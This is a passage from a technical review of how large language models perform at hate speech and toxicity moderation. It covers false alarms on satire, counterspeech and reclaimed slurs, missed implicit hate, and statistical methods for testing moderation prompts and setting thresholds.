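The paper's text gives different shares for some causes. For instance, it reports that in 47% of the false alarms, GPT-4 mistook the person being discussed for the target of an attack, as when a sports fan called a coach foolish. Humour appears only among the causes of misses. GPT-4 tended to pass comments it took for jokes, while human raters often called them toxic. Kumar and colleagues found a similar imbalance in GPT-3.5's mistakes in Reddit's world news community, where sarcasm accounted for 8% of false alarms and 21% of misses.

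This contradicts the Turkish results less than it seems to. The 2023 figures are shares of mistakes, so they don't show what fraction of the harmless jokes they were given the models flagged. The tasks also differ, since a joke can be toxic without being hateful.

Kumar and colleagues attributed many errors to missing context, so they reran 4,131 of GPT-3.5's mistakes with the parent comment included. This corrected 40% of the false alarms but only 6% of the misses. But they reran only mistakes, so the test could not show whether the parent comment would also have made some correct verdicts wrong. In Yue's later experiment, which covered all replies, including the parent comment did not improve any model's agreement with the human raters.

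### Topics that make a harmless comment look toxic

Some false alarms involve neither a joke nor an offensive word. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a yes-or-no verdict on tens of thousands of comments that people had judged harmless. A smaller model had sorted the comments by whether they contained an insult, slur or swear word.

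| Dataset | Flagged, offensive words present | Flagged, no offensive words | Share of false alarms with no offensive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 674 of 1,381 (49%) | 1,589 of 28,619 (6%) | 70% |
| SBIC | 2,315 of 6,462 (36%) | 1,686 of 23,457 (7%) | 42% |
| IsHate | 3,122 of 4,264 (73%) | 1,080 of 13,605 (8%) | 26% |

Harmless comments were five to nine times as likely to be flagged if they contained an offensive word. But most harmless comments contain no such word, and on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, these produced most of the false alarms, which a list of permitted swear words would not have prevented.

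The models' explanations for flagging comments were mostly unhelpful. One said that "Can you read?" probably came from someone who wanted to belittle another person's intelligence, which would fit almost any rude question. For the comment mentioned earlier, "Stop confusing liberals with facts", GPT-5's reasoning mode returned no reasoning, even though the researchers had requested a detailed summary. A team that wants to keep the reasoning for appeals should check that the model returns it.

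Wang and colleagues therefore took an indirect route. They had each model imagine who had written a comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", which GPT-4 Turbo had wrongly flagged, it imagined a participant in a heated online debate. A text-similarity program then measured whether the imagined scene was closer to a topic, such as politics, than the comment itself was. The score for a topic is

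share of scenes closer to the topic − share of scenes further from it

If 70% of the scenes for wrongly flagged comments move towards politics and 30% away from it, the score is 0.4. If the score for correctly passed comments is 0.1, the difference of 0.3 suggests that the model associates politics more with comments it wrongly flags than with those it correctly passes. This difference was clearly positive for politics, debate and conspiracy theories, and much smaller for race. GPT-4 Turbo had stronger associations than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it raised fewer false alarms overall.

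A scene that a model makes up on request may not have influenced its verdict. To test whether a scene can influence the verdict, the researchers put a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:", before each of 5,000 harmless comments and asked for a toxicity rating. The table shows the percentage of comments that each model then flagged.

| Speaker and topic in the introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1 (8B) |
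|---|---|---|---|
| Someone, something | 0.60 | 0.98 | 5.56 |
| A colleague, the workplace | 0.74 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| A politician, politics | 0.86 | 1.88 | 6.16 |
| A Democrat, politics | 0.60 | 1.36 | 5.74 |
| A Republican, politics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 6.62 |

The effect is real but small. The largest change, for GPT-3.5 and a Republican speaker, is 1.16 percentage points, or 58 of 5,000 comments, although that more than doubles the model's false positive rate. For GPT-4, the difference between the two parties is eight comments. The introductions change both the speaker and the topic, so the experiment can't show which one GPT-3.5 reacted to. The models are old, and the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Political satire combines a sensitive topic with words that may match the rule, and *SarcasTraps* found many false alarms on sarcastic political comments.

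### Quotation and counterspeech

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that Jews are born greedy is using a slander, while someone who writes that the charge "Jews are born greedy" goes back to medieval stereotypes is only mentioning it. Counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful or false claims) often has to mention the claim it answers.

Small models have done very badly at recognising counterspeech that quotes hate. In experiments by Melis and colleagues using the HateCheck test sentences, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of these cases on average, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. All three models had a higher error rate on this kind of sentence than on any other. They did somewhat better on counterspeech that referred to the hateful statement without quoting it, with error rates between 42% and 80%.

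A larger model did much better on a different dataset. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful statements with replies by human experts. GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of the replies and caught 80% of the hateful statements, while Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% and caught 63%.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. It flagged 15.8% of the replies for which it answered this question wrongly, compared with 4.5% of those for which it answered correctly. These figures also include replies to misinformation. The difference fits the idea that confusing mention with use causes many of the false alarms, though some replies may just be harder to interpret in general.

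GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of the replies with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the sample was tiny, since 28.6% fits two replies out of seven. Among the replies to misinformation, the models made fewer errors when the writer disagreed openly, with words like "fake" or "lying". Satire only implies disagreement, so it lacks the explicit signals that seem to help most.

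Gligorić and colleagues then changed the prompt in three ways. They explained the difference between use and mention and stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful. They added worked examples of both. They also asked the model to reason step by step, deciding whether the text used or mentioned the language before labeling it. The table shows GPT-4's results in percent.

| Task and prompt | Counterspeech flagged | Harmful statements caught |
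|---|---|---|
| Hate, original prompt | 8.89 | 80.00 |
| Hate, all three changes | 1.55 | 77.61 |
| Misinformation, original prompt | 10.21 | 91.98 |
| Misinformation, all three changes | 4.18 | 89.57 |

Adding only the explanation cut the false alarm rate on replies to hate speech to 5.4%, and adding only the examples cut it to 5.0%, with hardly any loss of recall. But experts wrote these replies to refute specific claims, and most counterspeech online is less tidy. In one comment that Kumar and colleagues reviewed, a user asked another whether he knew there were businessmen in the world "besides your Jew Boogeyman". The comment defends Jews without any phrase like "the claim that", and GPT-3.5 flagged it as hate speech.

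### Reclaimed slurs

When a post contains a reclaimed slur, its wording may not show the speaker's stance. A short greeting that contains the n-word can be warm from one author and contemptuous from another. Chance and Chang audited eight systems on the 300 community-labelled posts mentioned earlier, with 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (used against gay men) and the b-word (used against women).

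Four of the systems are general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, and four are built for moderation, including Google's ShieldGemma. Each system had to classify the author's use of the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Some moderation systems can only flag a text or pass it, so the researchers counted a flag as "derogatory".

Agreement with the annotators' majority was low throughout, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Whether a system was built for moderation made no consistent difference. Agreement was highest for the b-word, while for the n-word nearly every system had a negative kappa, which is worse than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only two systems ever beat the accuracy of always answering "reclaimed". WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots, but platforms do reuse such systems for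 other tasks.

Chance and Chang then tried a longer prompt that defined both uses, describing reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity. Accuracy improved for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and for WildChat, another general-purpose model. When the definitions changed a verdict, the new one was usually right for Gemma 2 and usually wrong for Llama 3.

The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the post's author belonged to the community in question. The annotators had received the same instruction, but it was not in the first prompt. Some of the improvement may come from this instruction, because posts often don't show whether the author belongs to the community.

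The definitions had a clearer effect on the explanations. "Identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" became some of the most characteristic words in the models' reasons for answering "reclaimed", whichever slur was in the post. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in their reasons for calling uses of the n-word derogatory. With the short prompt, the models had more often cited something in the post, such as an emoji or a hashtag. Borrowing the definition's words doesn't prove that a model ignored the post, since it can fairly say that a post shows no pride or camaraderie. But an explanation that only restates the definition gives a moderator nothing to check. In the short prompt's answer format, the label came before the reasoning, so the reasons could not have affected the verdict.

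ShieldGemma takes a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This rise may simply reflect greater leniency. A system that passed every post in this corpus would have an F1 of 0.74, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.59. Any change that makes ShieldGemma more lenient therefore moves its F1 towards 0.74, even if it gets no better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from other uses.

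Judging from the probabilities, leniency seems to explain most of the gain. On average, the added sentence lowered the violation probability by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift, which is a little too strong, since reclaimed uses benefited more overall. But for the n-word the two reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, the reduction was smaller for reclaimed uses (0.02) than for derogatory ones (0.05).

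### Better judgement or a higher threshold

An exception clause can reduce false alarms by helping the model tell protected posts from violations, or by making it flag fewer posts of every kind. If the clause lowers every score by the same amount, the effect is the same as raising the threshold, which a team can do without changing the policy. The clause is therefore worth including only if it works better than a higher threshold.

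Gligorić and colleagues' prompt almost certainly passes this test. Suppose that GPT-4's scores for hateful statements and for counterspeech form two bell curves of equal width. With the original prompt, GPT-4 flagged 80% of the hateful statements and 8.89% of the counterspeech, which would put the centres of the curves about 2.2 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold to match the new prompt's false positive rate of 1.55% would then have cut recall to about 51%, whereas the new prompt kept it at 77.6%. The original false positive rate has a margin of error of five points, but even if the true rate was 3.9%, the higher threshold would have cut recall to about 67%.

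A team that has the model's label probabilities can make the same comparison without assuming any curves. The team needs posts that the exception should protect and similarly worded posts that it should not protect, like the two about Norwegian thieves. The table shows invented results for 100 posts of each kind.

| Prompt | Satirical posts flagged | Sincere posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without the exception | 60 | 90 |
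| Without the exception, higher threshold | 25 | 62 |
| With an exception that only adds leniency | 25 | 63 |
| With an exception that separates the posts | 25 | 84 |

Both exceptions cut the false alarms from 60 to 25, so they would score the same on a test of satirical posts alone. But the lenient exception catches only one more sincere post than the higher threshold does, while the other exception catches 22 more.

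If the provider doesn't return the probabilities, the team can test the exception by replacing it with a general instruction such as "When in doubt, do not flag" and comparing the results. If the exception does no better, it probably isn't helping the model recognise satire.

No prompt wording can separate posts with identical text. If one author means the medal for the brave man as mockery and another means it as praise, the model needs information from outside the post, such as the account's description or earlier posts. Chance and Chang suggest sending cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers, and writing the policy in consultation with the communities that use the words. But a reviewer who sees only the post's text has no more information than the model did.

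## When implied hate is missed, and when harmless remarks are mistaken for it

Satire and quotation can look hateful because of the words they contain, whereas implied hate uses words that look harmless and leaves the reader to work out the attack. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language that disparages a person or group over a protected characteristic such as race or gender.

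### What the reader has to supply

Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, give the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The sentence contains no claim that women are less qualified, but it only makes sense if the reader assumes that hiring more of them would mean accepting weaker candidates.

Readers have to know what a coded term means to recognize it as hateful. For example, three pairs of brackets around a word, as in "(((they)))", are an antisemitic sign, but a reader can't work that out from the sentence alone.

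Whether a comment implies hate may depend on the conversation around it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in." The comment accuses people of crime because of where they come from if "they" are an immigrant family, but it isn't hate speech if "they" are a motorcycle gang.

Asking a model to reason might therefore help with the remark about women. It won't help with the brackets unless the model has already learned what they mean, or with the neighbourhood unless the prompt includes the earlier comments.

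ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed and found no dominant cause. In about 25%, the hateful meaning depended on how the tweet presented a person or group, in 19% on the link between two statements (as in "I like him and he's white"), and in 17% on slang or idiom. Coded symbols and irony each appeared in 15%.

### Three test sets and what their labels mean

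Most research on implicit hate uses one of three collections. ElSherief and colleagues built one of them, Latent Hatred, by gathering tweets from the most-followed accounts of American hate groups and removing those with openly offensive words. Crowd workers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful. The three workers who judged each tweet all agreed on fewer than half of the tweets. Other annotators then wrote down whom each implicitly hateful tweet attacked and what it implied. The non-hateful tweets came from the same accounts, so they mention many of the same groups and topics as the hateful ones.

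The Social Bias Frames collection, usually called SBIC, has 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and extremist sites. Many of the Reddit posts came from forums for offensive jokes. Workers judged whether each post could offend anyone. If a post referred to a group, they named the group and wrote out the stereotype. Because the main label is offensiveness, a crude insult to one person counts as a positive example even though most hate speech policies would allow it.

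For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, prompting it with hateful examples for half of them and harmless examples for the other half. About 98% contain no slur or swear word. The original labels record only which kind of example GPT-3 was given, and they are often wrong. Human raters judged 95% of the statements meant to be harmless as harmless, but only 68% of those meant to be toxic as toxic. The second figure fell to 40% when the researchers also steered GPT-3 to fool a classifier. A model that correctly passes a harmless statement labeled toxic would be marked as missing hate, so later studies often use only the statements that people have rated.

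### What commercial services missed

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. These services score text against fixed categories, and customers can't supply their own policy. The table shows the percentage of hateful texts each service missed and the percentage of harmless texts it flagged. It includes Civil Comments, where the hate is mostly explicit, for comparison.

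| Service | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: wrongly flagged | SBIC: missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged | Civil Comments: missed | Civil Comments: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9 | 7.2 | 25.1 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Google | 35.5 | 39.1 | 22.4 | 50.3 | 1.8 | 58.4 |
| Microsoft | 63.9 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| OpenAI | about 54 | 5.6 | 53.4 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| Perspective | 75.4 | 1.2 | 55.0 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 3.3 |

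The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33.2%, but that doesn't fit the other figures. Half the texts were hateful, so an accuracy of 70.3% and a false alarm rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.

Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in the two implicit sets than in Civil Comments. Google missed the fewest on ToxiGen, but only because it flagged so many statements overall. It flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless, so it was responding to the mention of Jewish people and hardly at all to what was said about them.

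Some of the misses come from cautious thresholds. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements, but its AUC was 0.83, so hateful statements usually scored higher than harmless ones. Its false alarm rate was only 1.2%, so a lower threshold could have caught many more hateful statements while keeping false alarms tolerable. Google's AUC was 0.65, too low for any threshold to make it reliable.

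### Chat models that flagged too much

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about language models in *Don't Go To Extremes*. They tested Llama 2 (7B), Mixtral (8x7B) and GPT-3.5 on all three collections, after removing posts with profanity and balancing the numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Each prompt contained six labelled examples and asked the question in one of five ways.

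Zhang and colleagues published precision and recall. In a balanced set, the false positive rate follows from these:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table shows the results on Latent Hatred in percent.

| Form of the question | GPT-3.5: recall | GPT-3.5: false positives | Mixtral: recall | Mixtral: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 62.6 | 19.7 | 83.4 | 61.1 |
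| "A: Yes" or "B: No" | 75.8 | 32.3 | 99.5 | 93.3 |
| Fill in "hateful" or "neutral" | 69.4 | 24.6 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Yes or no, then explain | 72.4 | 26.1 | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Yes or no, then name the target | 65.7 | 22.5 | 81.1 | 52.8 |

Mixtral flagged at least half of the harmless tweets with every prompt, and nearly everything with two of them. Llama 2 also raised many false alarms, flagging 63% of harmless tweets with the fill-in question. GPT-3.5 was more balanced.

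The researchers attribute the false alarms to mentions of sensitive groups and topics in harmless text. One post labelled harmless was the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports an attack without approving of it. Their explanation is plausible, but the labels also contribute to the errors. ElSherief and colleagues' classifier missed a tweet labelled hateful that contained the headline "three Muslims convicted". Both headlines read like ordinary news, and the text alone gives a model little basis for classifying them differently.

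On ToxiGen, GPT-3.5 flagged none of the harmless statements and caught between 92% and 97% of the hateful ones. The harmless statements in ToxiGen are much blander. One describes Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century, and another the relief of confiding in someone.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models' confidence could identify doubtful verdicts. They measured it by stated confidence, label probability, and agreement between repeated runs with different prompts or examples. Each measure stayed in a narrow range however hard the dataset was. Stated confidence was mostly between 0.7 and 0.8, while agreement between runs was usually above 0.9. Label probability was mostly above 0.9 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but between 0.5 and 0.7 for Mixtral.

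A confidence measure could therefore look well calibrated by luck. Mixtral was right about 61% of the time on Latent Hatred, which happened to match its usual label probability. The range of stated confidence may also be partly copied from the prompt, where the six examples gave figures between 60% and 90%.

On ToxiGen, label probability separated right verdicts from wrong ones well, with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.96. On Latent Hatred, its AUC was only 0.64 to 0.67, and that of stated confidence was 0.50 to 0.58. A platform that used confidence to decide which verdicts to send to human reviewers would find it least useful on the material where mistakes were most common.

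### How both findings can hold

The two studies tested different kinds of system. A commercial classifier with a high threshold passes whatever doesn't clearly resemble its training examples. A chat model has usually been trained not to produce harmful content, which may make it more likely to flag any sentence that mentions a minority group together with crime or violence.

But the type of system can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can make either error. When asked to answer "A: Yes" or "B: No", Mixtral flagged every SBIC post, including the harmless ones. With the same question on ToxiGen, it caught only 16% of the hateful statements and flagged no harmless ones. Testing on just one of these datasets would therefore have given a misleading picture of Mixtral's errors.

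The studies also measure over-flagging differently. Zhang and colleagues call a model over-sensitive when its recall exceeds its precision, but precision depends on how common hate is in the test set. With the yes-or-no question, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 76% and a recall of 63% on Latent Hatred, so it didn't count as over-sensitive. If only 10% of the tweets had been hateful, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 26%, and the model would have counted as badly over-sensitive. Its false positive rate of nearly 20% was also higher than that of four of the five commercial services on ToxiGen, although the harmless texts in ToxiGen were easier.

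Some of the disagreement on SBIC comes from differing definitions, since a service that looks for hate speech is marked wrong if it doesn't flag an offensive joke about one person.

Relying on group names can cause both errors. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often use names such as "black" to predict hate speech. A system that does this will tend to flag the headline about the vandals and miss the comment about the neighbourhood's crime rate, which names no group. Lowering its threshold for flagging would catch more insinuations but also flag more headlines.

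### Whether a new prompt recognises more hate or only flags more

As with satire exceptions, a new prompt has to do better than moving the threshold. Recall varied from 63% to 76% across the five questions put to GPT-3.5, but a team could have got nearly the same results that way. On the same bell-curve assumption, the centres for hateful and harmless tweets are about 1.2 standard deviations apart with every question.

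Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, repeated these questions on Latent Hatred with Qwen2.5-7B, a newer small model. They also tried their own prompt with different examples. They report only accuracy and F1 for the repeated questions, so the rates in the first three rows are calculated from those figures and the share of hateful tweets in the test. All figures are percentages.

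| Prompt | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 31 | 7 |
| Yes or no, with the target named | 40 | 12 |
| Fill in "hateful" or "neutral" | 87 | 49 |
| Kim and Lee's prompt, no examples | 76 | 34 |
| The same, eight random examples | 76 | 32 |
| The same, eight similar examples | 75 | 26 |
| The same, eight examples chosen by similarity or target | 78 | 23 |

Asking the model to name the target raised recall by nine points and false positives by five. By the bell-curve calculation, that is no better than lowering the threshold. But this wasn't a fair test of the idea, because in Zhang and colleagues' version of the prompt, the model names the target after answering yes or no, too late to use it in the verdict. Naming the target and the implied claim first might work better.

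Examples helped when they resembled the tweet under review. Random ones made almost no difference, while similar ones cut false positives by about a quarter with almost the same recall. The best method normally used examples about the same target group. It switched to the tweets that shared the most words with the one under review when the first choice was a poor match and the model seemed to be judging by a short quoted phrase. The method needs a large store of labelled tweets, and Kim and Lee drew theirs from the same collection as the test. The model may partly be copying the labels of similar cases, as Mishra and colleagues' experiments showed. Such copying is acceptable on a platform with consistent past decisions, but it won't help much with a new insinuation.

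The effect of defining implicit hate is less clear. Melis and colleagues tested a clause explaining that hate can be indirect or coded, using irony, stereotypes or misinformation. In their error analysis, they found that more detailed definitions helped with implicit hate, although the overall results described earlier were mixed. A team that adds such a clause should also test it on harmless remarks about the same groups.

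### Giving the model background knowledge

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, tried to supply the knowledge a reader from the targeted group would have. Their system first prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge a post as hateful, not hateful or unsure, and to indicate whether it needs advice. If it needs advice, the system retrieves Wikipedia text about the group, and a second copy of the model judges the post from that group's perspective. The first copy then gives the final verdict.

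One example of implied hate is a post whose writer wants America to return to how things were in the South. Wikipedia's account of slavery and segregation shows what that would mean for black Americans.

The test used 100 human-rated ToxiGen statements about each of six groups.

| Method | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.2% | 2.3% |
| With examples | 51.3% | 3.5% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 59.3% | 4.5% |
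| With advice based on Wikipedia | 75.0% | 3.1% |

Lowering the threshold would have produced nearly all of the gain from examples and most of the gain from reasoning. The advice helped much more than a lower threshold would have. At a false positive rate of 3.1%, lowering the threshold of the plain question would have raised recall to only about 47%. These estimates are rough because the samples were small and the figures average over groups with very different results. For instance, with the plain question, Gemini caught 75% of the hateful statements about black people but only 22% of those about Asians.

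The advised system also had the advantage of receiving the name of the target group with each post. On a platform, another step would have to identify the group, and it might fail on the neighbourhood comment. When the researchers removed only the advice, recall fell to 35%, lower than with the plain question. The first step evidently has a very high threshold for flagging posts without the advice, so the fairest comparison is with step-by-step reasoning, which the full system beat by about 16 points.

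In an earlier attempt to add knowledge, ElSherief and colleagues gave their classifier numerical summaries of facts about the people and groups in a tweet, but its F1 fell slightly. Gemini received the background as text and could relate it to the post, which may explain the different result.

Gemini had low recall with the plain question, while GPT-3.5 had recall above 90% on ToxiGen, but the samples and prompts differed. Newer open models also did well on ToxiGen in Deußer and colleagues' tests, so Gemini's result doesn't show that models have become worse since GPT-3.5.

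### Sorting posts by what they leave out

Wang and colleagues argue that different kinds of implied hate call for different methods. Their system sorts comments into three classes. "Shallow" comments have an obvious meaning, "targeted" ones allude to a person, group or event, and "context-dependent" ones are ambiguous without the surrounding conversation.

A small trained classifier handles the shallow comments in a few hundredths of a second. For targeted comments, GPT-4 first explains what the comment refers to, without being told to look for hate, and a small classifier then reads the comment and the explanation together. For context-dependent comments, GPT-4 follows a written guide on how to infer the missing background. To develop the guide, GPT-4 judges one of ten labelled comments, reviews its reasoning against the correct label, revises the guide and tries again.

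On English data, the system was more accurate than GPT-4 with five examples, scoring 82.3% compared with 75.4% on SBIC and 69.6% compared with 64.5% on Latent Hatred. Explaining the allusion seems to have helped most. On the targeted comments in Latent Hatred, accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 60.4% for a small classifier that saw only the comment.

That difference overstates the value of the explanations, because the classifier that read them also had further training on the test comments, using its own guesses as labels. A platform judging new posts one at a time couldn't do this without constant retraining. Wang and colleagues also don't report recall or false positives, so some of the gain could come from a better balance between the two.

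One comparison does show such a trade-off, with DuPL, a rival method based on debate between models over possible hateful elements. On Latent Hatred, DuPL had lower accuracy (66.9%) than the new system but a higher F1 (74.0 against 71.5). This is only possible if DuPL caught more of the hate and also raised more false alarms. A team with enough human reviewers might reasonably prefer DuPL.

The sorting mainly saves time and money. When Wang and colleagues gave the shallow English comments to GPT-4 with the written guide, accuracy rose by about seven points on both datasets, but GPT-4 took seconds or longer to judge each comment.

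### Errors that remain in newer models

Models now have much less trouble with open hate. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four recent models on HateCheck, where the hate is mostly explicit. Each model's average accuracy across hateful and harmless sentences was between 95% and 97%. However, Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hate aimed at women than for the same sentences aimed at other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Some of the hate Hy4 missed was direct, such as "I really can't stand women like you".

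Implied hate still accounts for far more than its share of the misses. In *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian posts, it made up 7% of the hate but about 22% of what GPT-5 missed and 31% of what a specially trained model missed. GPT-5 was therefore roughly four times as likely to miss an implicitly hateful post as an explicit one, and the trained model was six times as likely. GPT-5's better detection came with more false alarms on figurative language.

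Latent Hatred remains difficult too. Wang and colleagues reached 69.6% with GPT-4, and the score was lower with DeepSeek-V3 (63.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (61.5%). These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may do better. The labels probably also limit the score, because the original workers often disagreed.

In the misses that researchers publish, the attack is phrased as something respectable. Kim and Lee's system did not flag "I have even less sympathy for refugees now" because it treated the sentence as a personal opinion. Mistaking hate for opinion had already accounted for about a fifth of GPT-4's misses in Kumar and colleagues' review. Gajewska and colleagues' system did not flag a remark that most of the people cleaning up at the cinema are Asian, because it read like an observation. It also did not flag a question about why women are still fighting when they already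 have the vote. When someone wrote that a woman promoted so quickly must know how to communicate with male bosses, Wang and colleagues' system classified the comment as praise. The same weakness may contribute to the low recall on the intent criterion described earlier.

Better prompts could catch some of these missed cases, for instance by asking what the speaker wants the reader to conclude about the group. Others can't be judged from the text alone. Wang and colleagues' system also let through "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", which is labelled as a hateful allusion to the persecution of a minority. The same sentence could appear in a campsite's welcome email, so a model would need to see the conversation to tell the two uses apart.

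## Testing a prompt before relying on it

No wording, reasoning setting or answer format did best in every experiment described so far, so a team has to find out which prompt works on its own posts. The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix the policy and decide how costly each kind of error is.
2. Collect labelled posts, including plenty of hard cases.
3. Write several prompts that a reasonable person could defend, and run each more than once.
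4. Compare the verdicts post by post.
5. Choose a prompt using posts that played no part in writing it.
6. Set the threshold and decide which posts people will review.
7. Repeat the test when the policy, the prompt or the model changes.

### Putting a price on each error

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, describes a simple way to turn costs into a threshold. If a post has probability p of violating the policy, leaving it up costs on average p times the cost of a miss. Removing it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal. Removal becomes the cheaper choice when p is above

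threshold = cost of wrongful removal / (cost of a miss + cost of wrongful removal)

In Yadav's main example, a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful removal, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. A platform that considers a wrongful removal five times as bad as a miss would use 5/6, or about 0.83.

Human review adds a third choice with a fixed loss. If that loss is 0.5 in the same example, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to leave posts up when p is below 0.1, remove them when p is above 0.5 and send the rest to human reviewers.

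These calculations only work if p is a realistic probability. Yadav tested a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When it gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of human raters, on average, had called the comment toxic. A team should therefore correct the scores first, or try many thresholds on labelled posts and add up the harm from the errors at each.

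How much each kind of error matters is a value judgement, best made before anyone has seen the results and has a favourite prompt to defend. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, also recommend setting a target for agreement with the human labels in advance. The target should depend on what the labels are for and how well people agree with each other. The team can stop revising the prompt once it meets the target.

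### Building the test set

A random sample of the platform's posts shows how many false alarms to expect in normal use, but it will contain little satire or implied hate. The team therefore needs a second set of hard cases, scored separately. This set should pair each satirical post, quotation or insinuation with a similar post that deserves the opposite verdict.

Palla and colleagues propose keeping a "case library" of real edge cases, such as satire and regional cultural references. They suggest using it to find where a prompt applies an oversimplified rule to a complicated case, and then revising the prompt.

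Past decisions can also go into the prompt as examples. When Mazzoni and Failla had the model Jev pick which rule a Reddit comment had broken, adding the five most similar past decisions raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1% across six large communities. On a test with 41 of Facebook's hate speech policies, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 51.6%. The smaller model, Laya, got slightly worse on the Reddit comments. The model may repeat any mistakes in the past decisions, and cases included in the prompt can't also be used to test it.

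The test labels need checking too. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 test comments from German newspaper sites. Each disagreed with the original labels on 16 to 26 comments, and all four agreed that five of the original labels were wrong. Each also marked 18 to 45 comments as impossible to judge properly without more context.

Test sets are often too small to show that an error is rare. A prompt that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts still has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If a prompt flags none of 300 harmless posts, that only shows, with 95% confidence, that its false positive rate is below about 1%.

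If a prompt flags none of the harmless posts in a test, the upper limit on its false-positive rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of posts. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless posts. If the case library has only 30 satirical posts and the prompt flags none of them, it might still flag one satirical post in ten.

### Comparing verdicts post by post

The candidate prompts should vary the choices the team is debating and also details that seem unimportant, such as phrasing, layout and the order of questions. *The Gray Area* (2026) reports a test of 11 prompts on moderation decisions from Reddit. The standard deviation of macro-F1 across prompts was about 0.073 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.032 for one with 32 billion. Even the larger model's standard deviation may exceed the difference between two prompts a team is comparing.

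Running each prompt three times and taking the majority verdict removes most of the random variation. It doesn't replace comparing prompts, because, as Reiter and colleagues showed, a prompt can produce the same verdict on every run and an equally sensible prompt can still produce a different one.

Suppose prompts A and B each judge the same 1,000 posts.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
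| A right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Prompt A is 90% accurate and prompt B is 88%, but switching from one to the other would reverse 100 verdicts.

McNemar's test checks whether such a gap could be luck. It ignores the 900 posts on which both prompts are right or both are wrong, because they can't show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally accurate, the other 100 posts should split roughly evenly between them. The test measures how far the split is from even:

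χ² = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

The corresponding p-value is about 0.046, meaning that two equally accurate prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 4.6% of the time. That is just under the customary 5% limit, but an exact binomial calculation gives 5.7%, just over it. The evidence that A is more accurate is therefore weak, and its true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to four points.

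The same two-point gap can be convincing or meaningless, depending on how many verdicts differ:

| Only A right | Only B right | Verdicts that differ | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | 4.0 | 0.046 |
| 210 | 190 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

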